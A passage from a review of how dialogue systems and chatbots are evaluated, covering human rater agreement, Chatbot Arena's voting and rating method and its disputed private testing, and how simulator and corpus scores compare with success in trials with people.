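ABC-Eval was meant to improve agreement by asking more concrete questions, and it mostly did. When a second judge evaluated 100 conversations, most of the behaviour labels produced higher agreement than most of the ratings and pairwise choices. The pilot rounds suggest that how the work was organised mattered as much as how the labels were defined. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.18 when judges handled four to nine labels at once and 0.49 after Finch and colleagues divided the work into smaller tasks. Some of that gain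 came from better-educated judges, but alpha among graduates alone still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The practice conversations had a less visible effect. In the third pilot, alpha was 0.43 for all judges and 0.45 for those who passed.

In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023), the same researchers compared four groups of judges on the same conversations: the students who had held them, other students, experienced crowd workers and chatbot developers. Agreement between two crowd workers, measured by alpha, was 0.29 when they rated a conversation's overall quality and 0.47 when they chose the better of two conversations. For quality ratings, alpha between the crowd workers and the students who had held the conversations was only 0.23, so one outsider's opinion of a transcript is not a reliable guide to how the user felt.

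Low agreement about single conversations was less of a problem when comparing chatbots. Finch and colleagues found that students' and crowd workers' average ratings showed similar differences between chatbots. Pairwise choices varied more between groups. With both methods, developers saw larger differences between the chatbots than the other groups did, so a team that does its own judging may overestimate how much users will notice. However, the study included only three developers, all working on the same university chatbot.

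Averaging helps because judges' individual errors partly cancel out. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, measured how much. They had 124 crowd workers rate 200 typed conversations in which one person recommends films to another, on 18 qualities from accuracy to rapport. For each quality they calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the conversations themselves:

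reliability of an average over k judges = D ÷ (D + (J + E) ÷ k)

D is the variation between conversations, J is the variation between strict and lenient judges, and E is all other variation. Reliability for satisfaction ratings was 0.30 with one judge and 0.69 with about five. For ratings of how human the recommender seemed, it was 0.12 with one judge and 0.41 with five. By the same formula, satisfaction would need 7 judges and humanness 22 to reach 0.75, which the researchers count as good.

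Müller and colleagues also report a second reliability statistic, which was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. They attribute the zeros to differences in the judges' strictness. That explanation is doubtful, because the formula above already counts those differences as error and still gives 0.30 for satisfaction. The zeros may be an artefact of how they fitted the model.

Other recent results fall in the same range or somewhat higher. In *FACE* (2025), 109 workers made 20,962 judgements of recommendation systems, at about eight seconds each, with an average alpha of 0.44, compared with 0.33 for an older dataset of the same kind. For *IHBench* (2026), about 30 people in each of two studies judged how voice assistants recover from an interruption, and kappa was 0.43 and 0.40. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) calls the agreement among five language-technology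 experts substantial, but they gave the same overall rating to only 45 percent of 600 conversations. Experts seem to agree more than crowd workers. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the median alpha among experts was 0.55, although it was as low as 0.29 for some aspects of empathy.

Agreement depends as much on what judges are asked to rate as on who they are. *LoCar* (2026) tested in-car assistants and found that judges agreed well on whether the system used the right honorifics and handled harmful questions properly. They agreed less on whether it asked for clarification appropriately, because several responses could be partly acceptable. Slot scores largely miss this too, so neither method measures the appropriateness of clarification requests well.

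### Weaknesses of human ratings and their remedies

Vague questions are the most obvious problem, and better wording is the usual remedy. Li and colleagues tried 13 versions of their questions. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6 percent of judges gave the same answer. This rose to 86.7 percent when judges had to call one speaker interesting and the other boring. But each version had only about 20 answers, all about one pair of conversations that the researchers had picked because the better speaker was obvious. The difference is three or four people, which is weak evidence for any particular wording.

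Asking judges more questions doesn't necessarily add information. In the film study, judges' answers about satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system rose and fell together, and so did those about accuracy, understanding and ease of use. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every answer. They advise researchers to ask fewer questions of more judges, and to treat a language model used as a judge as just another rater. Training judges can also help. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), a study of empathy and negotiation in language models, the reliability of the judges' averaged scores rose from 0.77 during training to 0.88 after a calibration round.

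Another weakness is that most test conversations are short and take place between strangers. Smith and colleagues' judges exchanged six messages each way with the chatbot. BlenderBot3B won only 26 percent of first turns against the smaller model, apparently because it said "hi" less often, but it won 62 percent of sixth turns. Longer conversations also expose faults that single replies hide. Before their main study, Finch and colleagues tried out a chatbot called CEM, whose developers had reported excellent results for single empathetic replies. In 30-message conversations, students gave it an average of 1.1 out of 5. When one user asked what it did for work, it answered, "I am sure you will do great!" Testing whether a system remembers someone a week later would require repeated conversations with the same person.

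Longer conversations are also harder to judge. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, judges agreed less about conversations with several turns than about single exchanges, partly because they based their judgements on different turns.

The people in these conversations are often playing a part, as they were in MultiWOZ. Smith and colleagues gave each paid worker two sentences describing a character to play. Adiwardana and colleagues point out that people who know they are talking to a chatbot also sometimes say odd things just to test it. Researchers can instead release a system to people who want to use it and measure how long they talk and whether they return. Smith and colleagues expect such conversations to be more natural, but other groups would find the experiment hard to repeat, and the developers may have to work on what the product needs instead of their research question. Time spent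 is also ambiguous, since a user may keep talking because they enjoy the conversation or because the system keeps misunderstanding them.

Judges also can't be expected to know whether everything a chatbot says is true. Meena's judges had to reject factual errors, but they were told to use common sense, which won't reveal a wrong date. In one ACUTE-Eval comparison, judges chose the more knowledgeable of two systems. Both systems selected replies from a stored collection, but only one had access to Wikipedia passages, and judges chose it just 49 percent of the time. They may have been right, since the stored replies could contain plenty of facts. But the question measures how knowledgeable a speaker seems, and judges can agree about that without checking any statements. When Li and colleagues tested the wording, all the judges gave the same answer to one version of the question.

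*From Passive to Persuasive* also asked its judges about factual plausibility, but dropped those items because the judges systematically disagreed. ABC-Eval treats fact-checking as a separate task with its own training, which is better but slow. Finch and colleagues paid $1.96 per conversation for this task, or about six minutes' work at their target rate, compared with $0.44 for spotting insults. In specialised subjects, even a careful crowd worker may not recognise which statements need checking, so researchers would need judges who know the subject and have time to consult sources.

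## What do public votes between chatbots measure?

Recruited judges cost money, so studies that use them usually cover a few hundred conversations. Chatbot Arena, a public website, gets free judgements from anyone who wants to try out language models. Its votes are fairly good evidence of which of two models people prefer, although people partly prefer longer and friendlier answers. The votes are much weaker evidence about conversations with several turns, because most follow a single question and answer.

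Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023 through the research organisation LMSYS. It became a company in 2025, as Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reports, and has since shortened its name to Arena. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. These totals probably include its separate rankings for images, video and programming.

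*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types any question or request and two anonymous models answer side by side. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. Visitors who can't decide after the first answers can keep chatting with both models. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because they could not expect so many strangers to apply the same standard. Recruited judges often make pairwise choices too, but they usually read other people's conversations, while Arena visitors judge answers to their own questions.

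### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that had faced stronger opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model a rating, R, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A program then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The number 400 only sets the scale, which comes from chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

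If A has a rating of 1,300 and B has 1,200, the exponent is −100 ÷ 400 = −0.25. 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so A's chance against B is 1 ÷ 1.56, or about 64 percent. If a third model, C, has 1,100, the formula gives A a 76 percent chance against C, even if no one has voted on that pair. That prediction could be wrong if, for example, A is best at poetry and C is best at programming.

Ratings at the top are very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary, lists the leading text model in early September 2026 at 1,507 points and the top ten all above 1,492. A model with a 15-point lead over another wins about 52 percent of the votes between them. The second model was two points behind the first, and both ratings had margins of error of four or five points, so their order was uncertain.

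### Do voters choose better answers?

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes on a random sample of battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced one of two weaker models. Graduate students judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, and spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the visitors in 73 to 83 percent of battles and with each other in 79 to 90 percent. The researchers describe this as high agreement.

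The agreement rates are less impressive after accounting for chance. GPT-4-Turbo won 76 to 81 percent of the battles according to visitors and 83 to 89 percent according to the students. Leaving ties aside, two people who picked winners at random at those rates would still agree 67 to 75 percent of the time. The test shows that visitors and careful judges preferred the same model, but is weak evidence that they agreed about particular answers. Chiang and colleagues think visitors agreed less with the students mostly because the visitors made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That could also explain why GPT-4-Turbo's lead was smaller among visitors.

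Results also depend on what visitors ask. In a comparison judged by another language model, GPT-4 beat the open model Llama-2-70b 97 percent of the time on 30 prompts about programming games in Python, but only 53 percent of the time on 30 prompts about films. If visitors asked mostly about films, the two models would rank almost equally.

A much larger study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), tracked how votes changed over time, using 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 between models whose versions never changed. When visitors picked a winner, they chose the higher-rated model about 67 percent of the time, and this share stayed flat through 2024. But for the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years,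 from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

Individual visitors also became stricter, and neither harder prompts nor changes to the website explained the trend. Smith and colleagues had a similar problem with recruited judges, whose separate ratings depended on the day. Comparisons seem to be more consistent over time than judgements about whether an answer is good enough.

Higher ratings also didn't mean that visitors were more satisfied. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78 percent of the time. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6 percent of battles at the end of the period, up from 19.4 percent at the start.

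The voters are also unrepresentative of the public. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, and in the later study the most active 1 percent cast 22 percent of the votes.

### Length, formatting and tone

By 2024, some models ranked higher than users' experience seemed to justify. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tests whether the way answers looked was responsible. Its method, called style control, adds terms for differences in style to the Bradley-Terry calculation. The term for length starts from this fraction:

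(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

The length term is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists. The program estimates the models' ratings and the effects of style together, so a model gets less credit for wins that the length or formatting of its answers would predict.

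Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times the 0.031 for lists, the most influential kind of formatting. The adjustment left the top model in place but changed the ranks of several others substantially. In the table, the "hard" prompts are a more demanding subset, and models can share a rank.

| Model | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
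|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The adjusted ranking may still be inaccurate. Working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, and style control may then discount some of the improvement as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledges this and planned randomised experiments to separate length from quality. Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, but in August 2025 it went back to the ordinary calculation for models that search the web, because style seemed to affect those votes differently.

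Tone also affects votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and mildly negative ones 78 percent. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65 percent of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Emojis had almost no effect of their own. Adjusting for tone as well as format lowered the standing of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7.

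These results concern friendliness. They do not show whether voters also reward a model for agreeing with them when they are wrong. Testing that would require knowing what each voter believed and whether it was true.

Style control also can't correct for errors that voters fail to notice. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

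### Private tests and unequal data

Developers can train models to win votes. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on LMArena's leaderboard. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly released version and changed its rules.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of about 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The team found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions under false names and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between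 January and March.

Choosing the best of several scores raises the expected result even if the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. To show this, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

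The team also simulated the advantage, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Singh and colleagues' second complaint was that companies received unequal amounts of data. A company whose model takes part in a battle can see what the visitor asked, which is useful for training. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 percent. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34 percent of battles, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3 percent. The site had also effectively retired 205 models without announcing it, although its official list of retired models had only 47.

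To estimate how much the Arena data helped, the team trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. When the share of Arena data increased from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts from the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. This suggests the model learned to answer Arena's kind of question well without becoming much better in general.

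LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this:

- The simulated gains depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.
- The margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality.
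- Any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy published in March 2024.
- ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the training result did not show what would happen in real votes.
- Open models accounted for 40.9 percent of the leaderboard, not 8.8 percent.

The last disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9 percent) separately from models with downloadable weights (29.7 percent). Together these make 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

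LMArena is right that the identical copies don't prove the ratings wrong, but overlapping margins let a company pick the luckier score. Even LMArena's estimate of 11 points is large compared with the roughly 15 points that separated first from tenth place in September 2026. New votes should remove an advantage that came from luck, because they test the chosen version again, but not one that came from choosing the version whose style voters liked best. Willison also objected that LMArena's first public replies did not address the unpublished scores, from which the public could have learned how well a company's other attempts had done.

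Arena has since changed some of its practices. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. It also began removing votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, promises a public list of retired models. The policy still lets companies test several private versions, with no stated maximum, and receive the results and conversation data privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published.

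Arena has also published its scoring code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the private tests. Some of the companies it ranks are now potential customers for its paid evaluation service. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this service has reached 100 million dollars in annualized revenue. This gives Arena a financial reason to keep model developers happy, which makes the unpublished tests harder to accept on trust.

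### How many votes concern a conversation?

Battles in the data that Chiang and colleagues describe averaged 1.3 turns. Every battle has at least one turn, so at most about 30 percent went beyond the first exchange, and at most about 7.5 percent reached five. The short MultiWOZ conversation about a train to Birmingham has five exchanges.

More recent figures are similar. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that 17.76 percent of battles were multi-turn, so more than four in five consisted of one message and two answers. Even a "multi-turn" battle may include only one follow-up question. High marks for single answers don't guarantee good long conversations, as the chatbot CEM showed.

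*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well models perform in sustained tasks. "Persuasive" seems too dismissive, since students who checked the facts preferred GPT-4-Turbo even more strongly than visitors did. The point about sustained tasks is better supported, because a model can win a vote without having to remember an earlier request, ask what the visitor meant or recover from a misunderstanding. Arena ratings are also only weakly related to how well a model can play the user in a test conversation.

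Arena has begun to collect votes from later in conversations. Since March 2026 it has turned 10 percent of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and since May those votes have counted towards the rankings. These battles include the earlier conversation, and they more often involve long or difficult requests. But the visitor compares only two options for the next reply, and the competing models may not have written the earlier ones.

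In MultiWOZ's corpus-based tests, a system also has to continue a conversation that someone else began, though an Arena visitor can at least react to the new reply. Arena found that models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. It now corrects for this, and it also corrects for visitors' tendency to favour the answer on the left.

Other designs come closer to measuring a whole conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking from 2025 in which users can make several comparisons within one conversation and switch to the winning model. In June 2026, Arena introduced Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks using signs such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to correct the model.

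One of Arena's measures, steerability, concerns how a model responds to correction. At first it counted only whether the model fixed a mistake immediately after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the calculation to include every reply it can judge. Repeated corrections still count more than a single one that the model resolves at once.

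## Have higher benchmark scores meant more success with people?

Higher scores on recorded dialogues have sometimes meant more success with people, but developers can't count on it. The evidence comes from a few studies between 2019 and 2022 that tested the same systems on recorded dialogues and with people. Replacing one component with a higher-scoring one usually helped, as long as the score measured something the rest of the system needed. Training a system to raise its own Success rate improved that score by many points on the recordings but led to no detectable improvement with users.

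Many developers did not run both kinds of test. Of the 13 papers that Nekvinda and Dušek examined, seven reported only BLEU, Inform and Success, four had people rate single replies, and two had people judge whole dialogues. Some studies also used a cheaper test, in which a program called a user simulator plays the user.

### Three trackers in reverse order

In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built 16 dialogue systems from interchangeable parts using ConvLab, an open-source platform for assembling and testing such systems. They gave every system the same 1,000 tourist tasks to complete with a simulated user.

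The simulator followed hand-written rules, unlike later ones built on language models. It started with a goal like those in MultiWOZ and kept a stack of things it still had to say or ask. At each turn, a neural model converted the system's reply into dialogue acts, and the rules updated the stack and chose the next act. The simulator then picked a stored sentence to express that act. A task counted as a success if, within 20 exchanges, the system had given every requested item and offered a venue that met every constraint.

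Four of the systems differed only in their tracker. They shared a hand-written policy and took their replies from a store of recorded sentences.

| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy (%) | Simulated tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MDBT | 15.57 | 18.8 |
| SUMBT | 46.65 | 27.8 |
| TRADE | 48.62 | 22.4 |
| COMER | 48.79 | 17.3 |

SUMBT, TRADE and COMER ranked in the opposite order on completed tasks from their order on joint goal accuracy. Their accuracies are so close that the benchmark order means little, but the gaps of about five points in completed tasks are larger than chance would usually produce over 1,000 tasks. The first and last of the three were more than ten points apart. MDBT completed about as many tasks as COMER, even though its joint goal accuracy was less than a third of COMER's.

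Takanobu and colleagues suggest that noisy labels may explain the mismatch. Later label corrections support this explanation for one pair of models, since SUMBT outperforms TRADE on MultiWOZ 2.4, as it did in the simulated tasks.

Label errors can't explain why all four systems did so badly, though. The group also built a system with the same policy and store of replies, but without the tracker. Instead, a model based on BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google, extracted dialogue acts from each message, and hand-written rules updated the state. This system completed 80.9 percent of the tasks.

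The gap exists mainly because the trackers lose the user's intentions. A dialogue act records that the user is asking for a postcode or wants to confirm the time of a booking. The trackers output only slots and values, so the policy receives no record that the user asked anything. Joint goal accuracy doesn't count these intentions, and even a tracker with a perfect score would have left them out.

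The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trackers, because the hand-written policy relied on dialogue acts. The group also paired two trackers, SUMBT and TRADE, with LaRL, a trained model that rereads the user's message before replying. SUMBT's result rose from 27.8 to 40.4 percent and TRADE's from 22.4 to 30.8 percent, both still far below 80.9 percent.

### How mistakes build up

Mistakes also last longer in a live conversation, where the system has to continue from its own earlier replies rather than a human clerk's. Takanobu and colleagues give an example in which the simulated user wants a moderately priced hotel with free parking. The system with the SUMBT tracker recorded the parking but not the price, and replied with a booking reference instead of suggesting a hotel. The simulated user asked for the postcode three times, and each time the system thanked it or said goodbye. When a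 paid worker asked the same system for the phone number of Sheep's Green, a local attraction, it asked what time they would like to leave.

Such errors can spread further in longer tasks. The group gave nine of its systems 100 tasks each in one, two and three domains. The pipeline with BERT and hand-written rules completed 87 percent of the one-domain tasks, 78 percent of the two-domain tasks and 69 percent of the three-domain tasks. DAMD, an end-to-end system, completed 65, 34 and 12 percent. Three other systems, including both that used the SUMBT tracker, completed none of the three-domain tasks.

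Developers of open-domain systems have found something similar. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022) cites a finding that leading models matched people at writing single replies but did worse than people over an entire dialogue. The paper lists consistency, adaptation and recovery from errors among the things that tests on fixed conversations miss.

### The same systems with people

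Takanobu and colleagues then hired 100 crowd workers to try each of five systems. The workers received a goal, typed to the system and judged whether it had completed the task.

| System | Success with the simulator (%) | Success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, rule-based tracker and policy | 80.9 | 62 |
| SUMBT, rule-based policy | 27.8 | 27 |
| BERT, rule-based tracker, LaRL | 47.7 | 23 |
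| DAMD (end-to-end) | 48.5 | 23 |
| SUMBT, LaRL | 40.4 | 14 |

The pipeline with hand-written rules had the highest success rate by a wide margin, both in simulation and with people. Among the other systems, results in simulation were a poor predictor of results with people. The system with SUMBT and a rule-based policy came last of the five in simulation but second with people, although 100 conversations are too few to distinguish a success rate of 27 percent from one of 23 percent.

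The three systems that learned from data how to choose their replies each lost about 25 points when people replaced the simulator. The group attributes the drop to the narrow range of language in MultiWOZ, which had shaped both the systems and the simulator. People used phrasing that neither covered. They also did things the simulator didn't, such as checking that the system had booked seven seats on a train. The winning pipeline answered that question by repeating the reference number, but the group still lists the conversation as a success.

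The group calculated the correlation between simulated and human results for each system and found values from 0.46 to 0.72. They call these correlations moderate and recommend simulation mainly for early development. Simulation seems reasonable for finding a system that is clearly better or worse than the rest, but the table offers little evidence that it can reliably make finer distinctions.

### The eighth challenge

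By then the tracking challenges had become the Dialog System Technology Challenges, and their organisers had begun to test whole systems. *Results of the Multi-Domain Task-Completion Dialog Challenge* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in the eighth round to build a complete system for MultiWOZ's tourist tasks. Each entry attempted 500 tasks with ConvLab's user simulator. Paid workers then held about 100 conversations with each team's best systems, and their judgements alone decided the final ranking.

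| Team | Success with the simulator (%) | Success with people (%) | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.8 | 65.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 88.6 | 65.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 82.2 | 64.1 | 4 |
| 4 | 80.6 | 62.9 | 5 |
| 5 | 79.4 | 68.3 | 1 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 43.6 | 7 |
| 7 | 56.6 | 25.8 | 9 |
| 8 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 10 |
| 9 | 54.0 | 18.8 | 11 |
| 10 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 6 |
| 11 | 34.8 | 36.5 | 8 |
| Organisers' baseline | 63.4 | 56.5 | – |

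The teams are numbered by their rank with the simulator. The simulator and human rankings have a correlation of about 0.74, mostly because both put the same five teams at the top.

Team 5 rose from fifth place to first. The team had further trained GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, to predict the state, the next action and the reply. Its 2.5-point lead over about 100 conversations could be luck, but its higher rating for understanding is much harder to attribute to chance. Workers gave the system 4.15 out of 5 for understanding them, while the other four leading teams got between 3.54 and 3.74.

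Teams 7, 8 and 9 lost 31 to 35 points with people. All three used policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gets a reward when they lead to success. Developers often let such a program practise on a simulator because practice with people costs too much. *Robust Conversational AI with Grounded Text Generation* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2020) warns that the program then picks up the simulator's biases. This can't be the whole explanation, since Team 3 also used such a policy and lost only 18 points.

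Teams 10 and 11 did slightly better with people than with the simulator. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the simulator was too closely tied to the existing dataset.

A second task in the same track gave a similar result. Teams had to predict what a user would say next in an unfamiliar domain, such as booking a flight. According to *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge*, the team with the best automatic score came third of four when people judged the predictions.

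### The ninth challenge and its database check

The workers who judged dialogues in the eighth challenge couldn't see the database, so they couldn't tell whether a phone number was real. To address this, the organisers of the ninth challenge required workers who called a dialogue successful to enter the details they had received, and looked these up afterwards (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-Domain Task Completion Dialog Challenge II at DSTC9*). The final ranking used the average of the success rates before and after this check. The organisers also raised the number of human conversations to 500 for each of the seven best teams.

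| Team | Success with the simulator (%) | Workers' verdict (%) | After the database check (%) | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0 | 79.4 | 70.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 91.4 | 80.8 | 68.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 5 |
| 4 | 89.8 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 66.4 | 50.4 | 7 |
| 6 | 67.7 | 80.4 | 60.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 57.8 | 82.6 | 62.0 | 3 |
| 8 | 52.6 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 9 |
| 9 | 44.4 | 67.2 | 43.2 | 8 |
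| 10 | 21.4 | 33.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Organisers' baseline | 85.0 | 82.4 | 56.8 | – |

Workers overestimated how often the systems succeeded. About a quarter of the dialogues they called successful for Team 7 failed the factual check, as did almost a third of those for the baseline. A user can leave satisfied with a wrong phone number, so even a trial with people needs an independent check of the facts.

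The simulator's ranking again roughly matched the human ranking, with a rank correlation of about 0.79, but again had some large errors. Team 7 scored 32 points lower than Team 4 with the simulator but higher with people, both before and after the check. Team 4 beat the baseline by almost 5 points with the simulator, but in the average that decided the human ranking, it trailed the baseline by about 9.

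Li and colleagues say the database is partly why Teams 6 and 7 were misplaced, as their systems often gave details that matched no record. The simulator's success rate in this round also required a match, which penalised both teams heavily. But they keep their places when only successes checked against the database count, so the matching requirement doesn't explain why they did so much better with people than Teams 4 and 5. The organisers say the size of the gap is still unclear.

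They also measured how often each system completed its simulated dialogues. *AuGPT* (2021), which describes one of the entries, explains that a simulated dialogue is complete when the system has met all the user's requests. It is successful only if the system also found the right venue and made any booking correctly. Team 7 completed 87.1 percent of its simulated dialogues but succeeded in only 57.8 percent, so its main weakness was accuracy. Team 4 completed 94.6 percent and succeeded in 89.8 percent, yet workers judged only 69.2 percent of its dialogues successful. Its system probably handled the simulator's stock sentences better than people's own wording.

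The best success rate before any database check rose from 68.3 to 82.6 percent in a year, which the organisers also saw as great progress. The comparison is weak because they had changed how they drew up the tasks and what they asked of workers. Their own baseline reached 82.4 percent in the ninth round, almost level with the best team.

### A system trained on its own score

Both challenges compared a simulator with people. Lubis and colleagues added the corpus-based scores that most papers report. Their trial included LAVA, a system that several of them had built in 2020. LAVA first learned to imitate the clerks in MultiWOZ, then trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward was the corpus-based Success rate, the same measure that papers use to compare systems.

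The group tested four systems on the MultiWOZ test set. It also tested each system in 1,000 conversations with ConvLab's simulator and 400 with paid workers. The group calls the Inform rate "Match".

| System | Match (%) | Corpus Success (%) | Success with the simulator (%) | Success with people (%) | Workers' rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA | 97.5 | 94.8 | 40.0 | 63.25 | 3.44 |
| HDSA | 88.9 | 74.5 | 25.9 | 55.25 | 3.09 |
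| LAVA+PLAS | 88.3 | 73.4 | 45.3 | 63.0 | 3.34 |
| AuGPT | 83.3 | 67.2 | 83.3 | 90.75 | 4.34 |
| Human clerks | 90.4 | 82.3 | – | – | – |

LAVA scored 12.5 points higher than the human clerks whose conversations make up the test. The clerks fully completed the task in every test dialogue, so a perfect measure would give them 100 percent, but the script marked almost one dialogue in five as a failure. A program that outscores the clerks has learned what the script accepts, but would not necessarily serve a tourist better. LAVA still leads with Nekvinda and Dušek's scripts, but by less, at 93.5 percent against 90.9.

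LAVA succeeded in 63 percent of its conversations with people and AuGPT in 91 percent. That put AuGPT ahead by 27.5 points, after it had trailed LAVA by 27.6 on corpus Success. The margins of error in the human trial are about five points for LAVA and three for AuGPT, too small for chance to account for the reversal.

LAVA worked under different conditions in the two tests, so the difference in results should not be attributed entirely to its reward. On the recordings, it received the gold dialogue state. With people, it relied on a separate tracker with a joint goal accuracy of 52.26 percent and on hand-written rules to fill in the placeholders. AuGPT does its own tracking in both tests. It is also built on GPT-2, so it had seen vastly more text than LAVA.

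LAVA+PLAS is a cleaner comparison because it has the same basic design as LAVA, used the same tracker with people, and differs only in its training. Its reward came from a critic, a model that estimates how likely a reply is to lead to a successful dialogue. The critic scores each reply given what the clerk and the user had actually said up to that point, so a reply that doesn't fit the conversation tends to get a lower reward. LAVA beat LAVA+PLAS by 21.4 points on corpus Success, but with people the difference was a quarter of a point, or one dialogue in 400.

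### What four systems can and can't establish

Lubis and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each measure and success with people. It was −0.62 for Match, −0.46 for corpus Success and 0.99 for success with the simulator. They conclude that the corpus-based rates have a moderate inverse correlation with human judgement, which would mean that systems with higher scores tend to be judged worse by people.

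Four systems are too few to support that. If Match were unrelated to human success, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.62 would still occur about 38 percent of the time. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could lie anywhere between −0.99 and +0.84. The correlation is also negative only because of AuGPT, and without that system it is about +0.47 over the remaining three. The same doubt applies to the critic, which the group proposes as a better measure, because a correlation as strong as its 0.76 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

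The simulator's result is more robust. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation as strong as its 0.99 only about 1 percent of the time, and the correlation stays at about 0.96 without AuGPT. However, four systems as far apart as these are easy to rank. The simulator ranked systems less accurately in the two challenges, where more systems competed and many were close together. It also greatly underestimated success here, giving LAVA 40 percent where people had 63 percent, but overestimated it for most systems in the other studies, so its percentages don't predict how often users will succeed.

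The trial is strong evidence that a system with a much higher corpus Success score than another can still do worse with people. It doesn't show that higher-scoring systems are generally worse.

### Narrower language

Training on the score may also have affected the wording of the systems' replies. Nekvinda and Dušek counted the distinct words and three-word sequences in the replies of 13 systems on the MultiWOZ test set, after replacing names and numbers with placeholders. The table shows six of the systems. SOLOIST, like AuGPT, is built on GPT-2.

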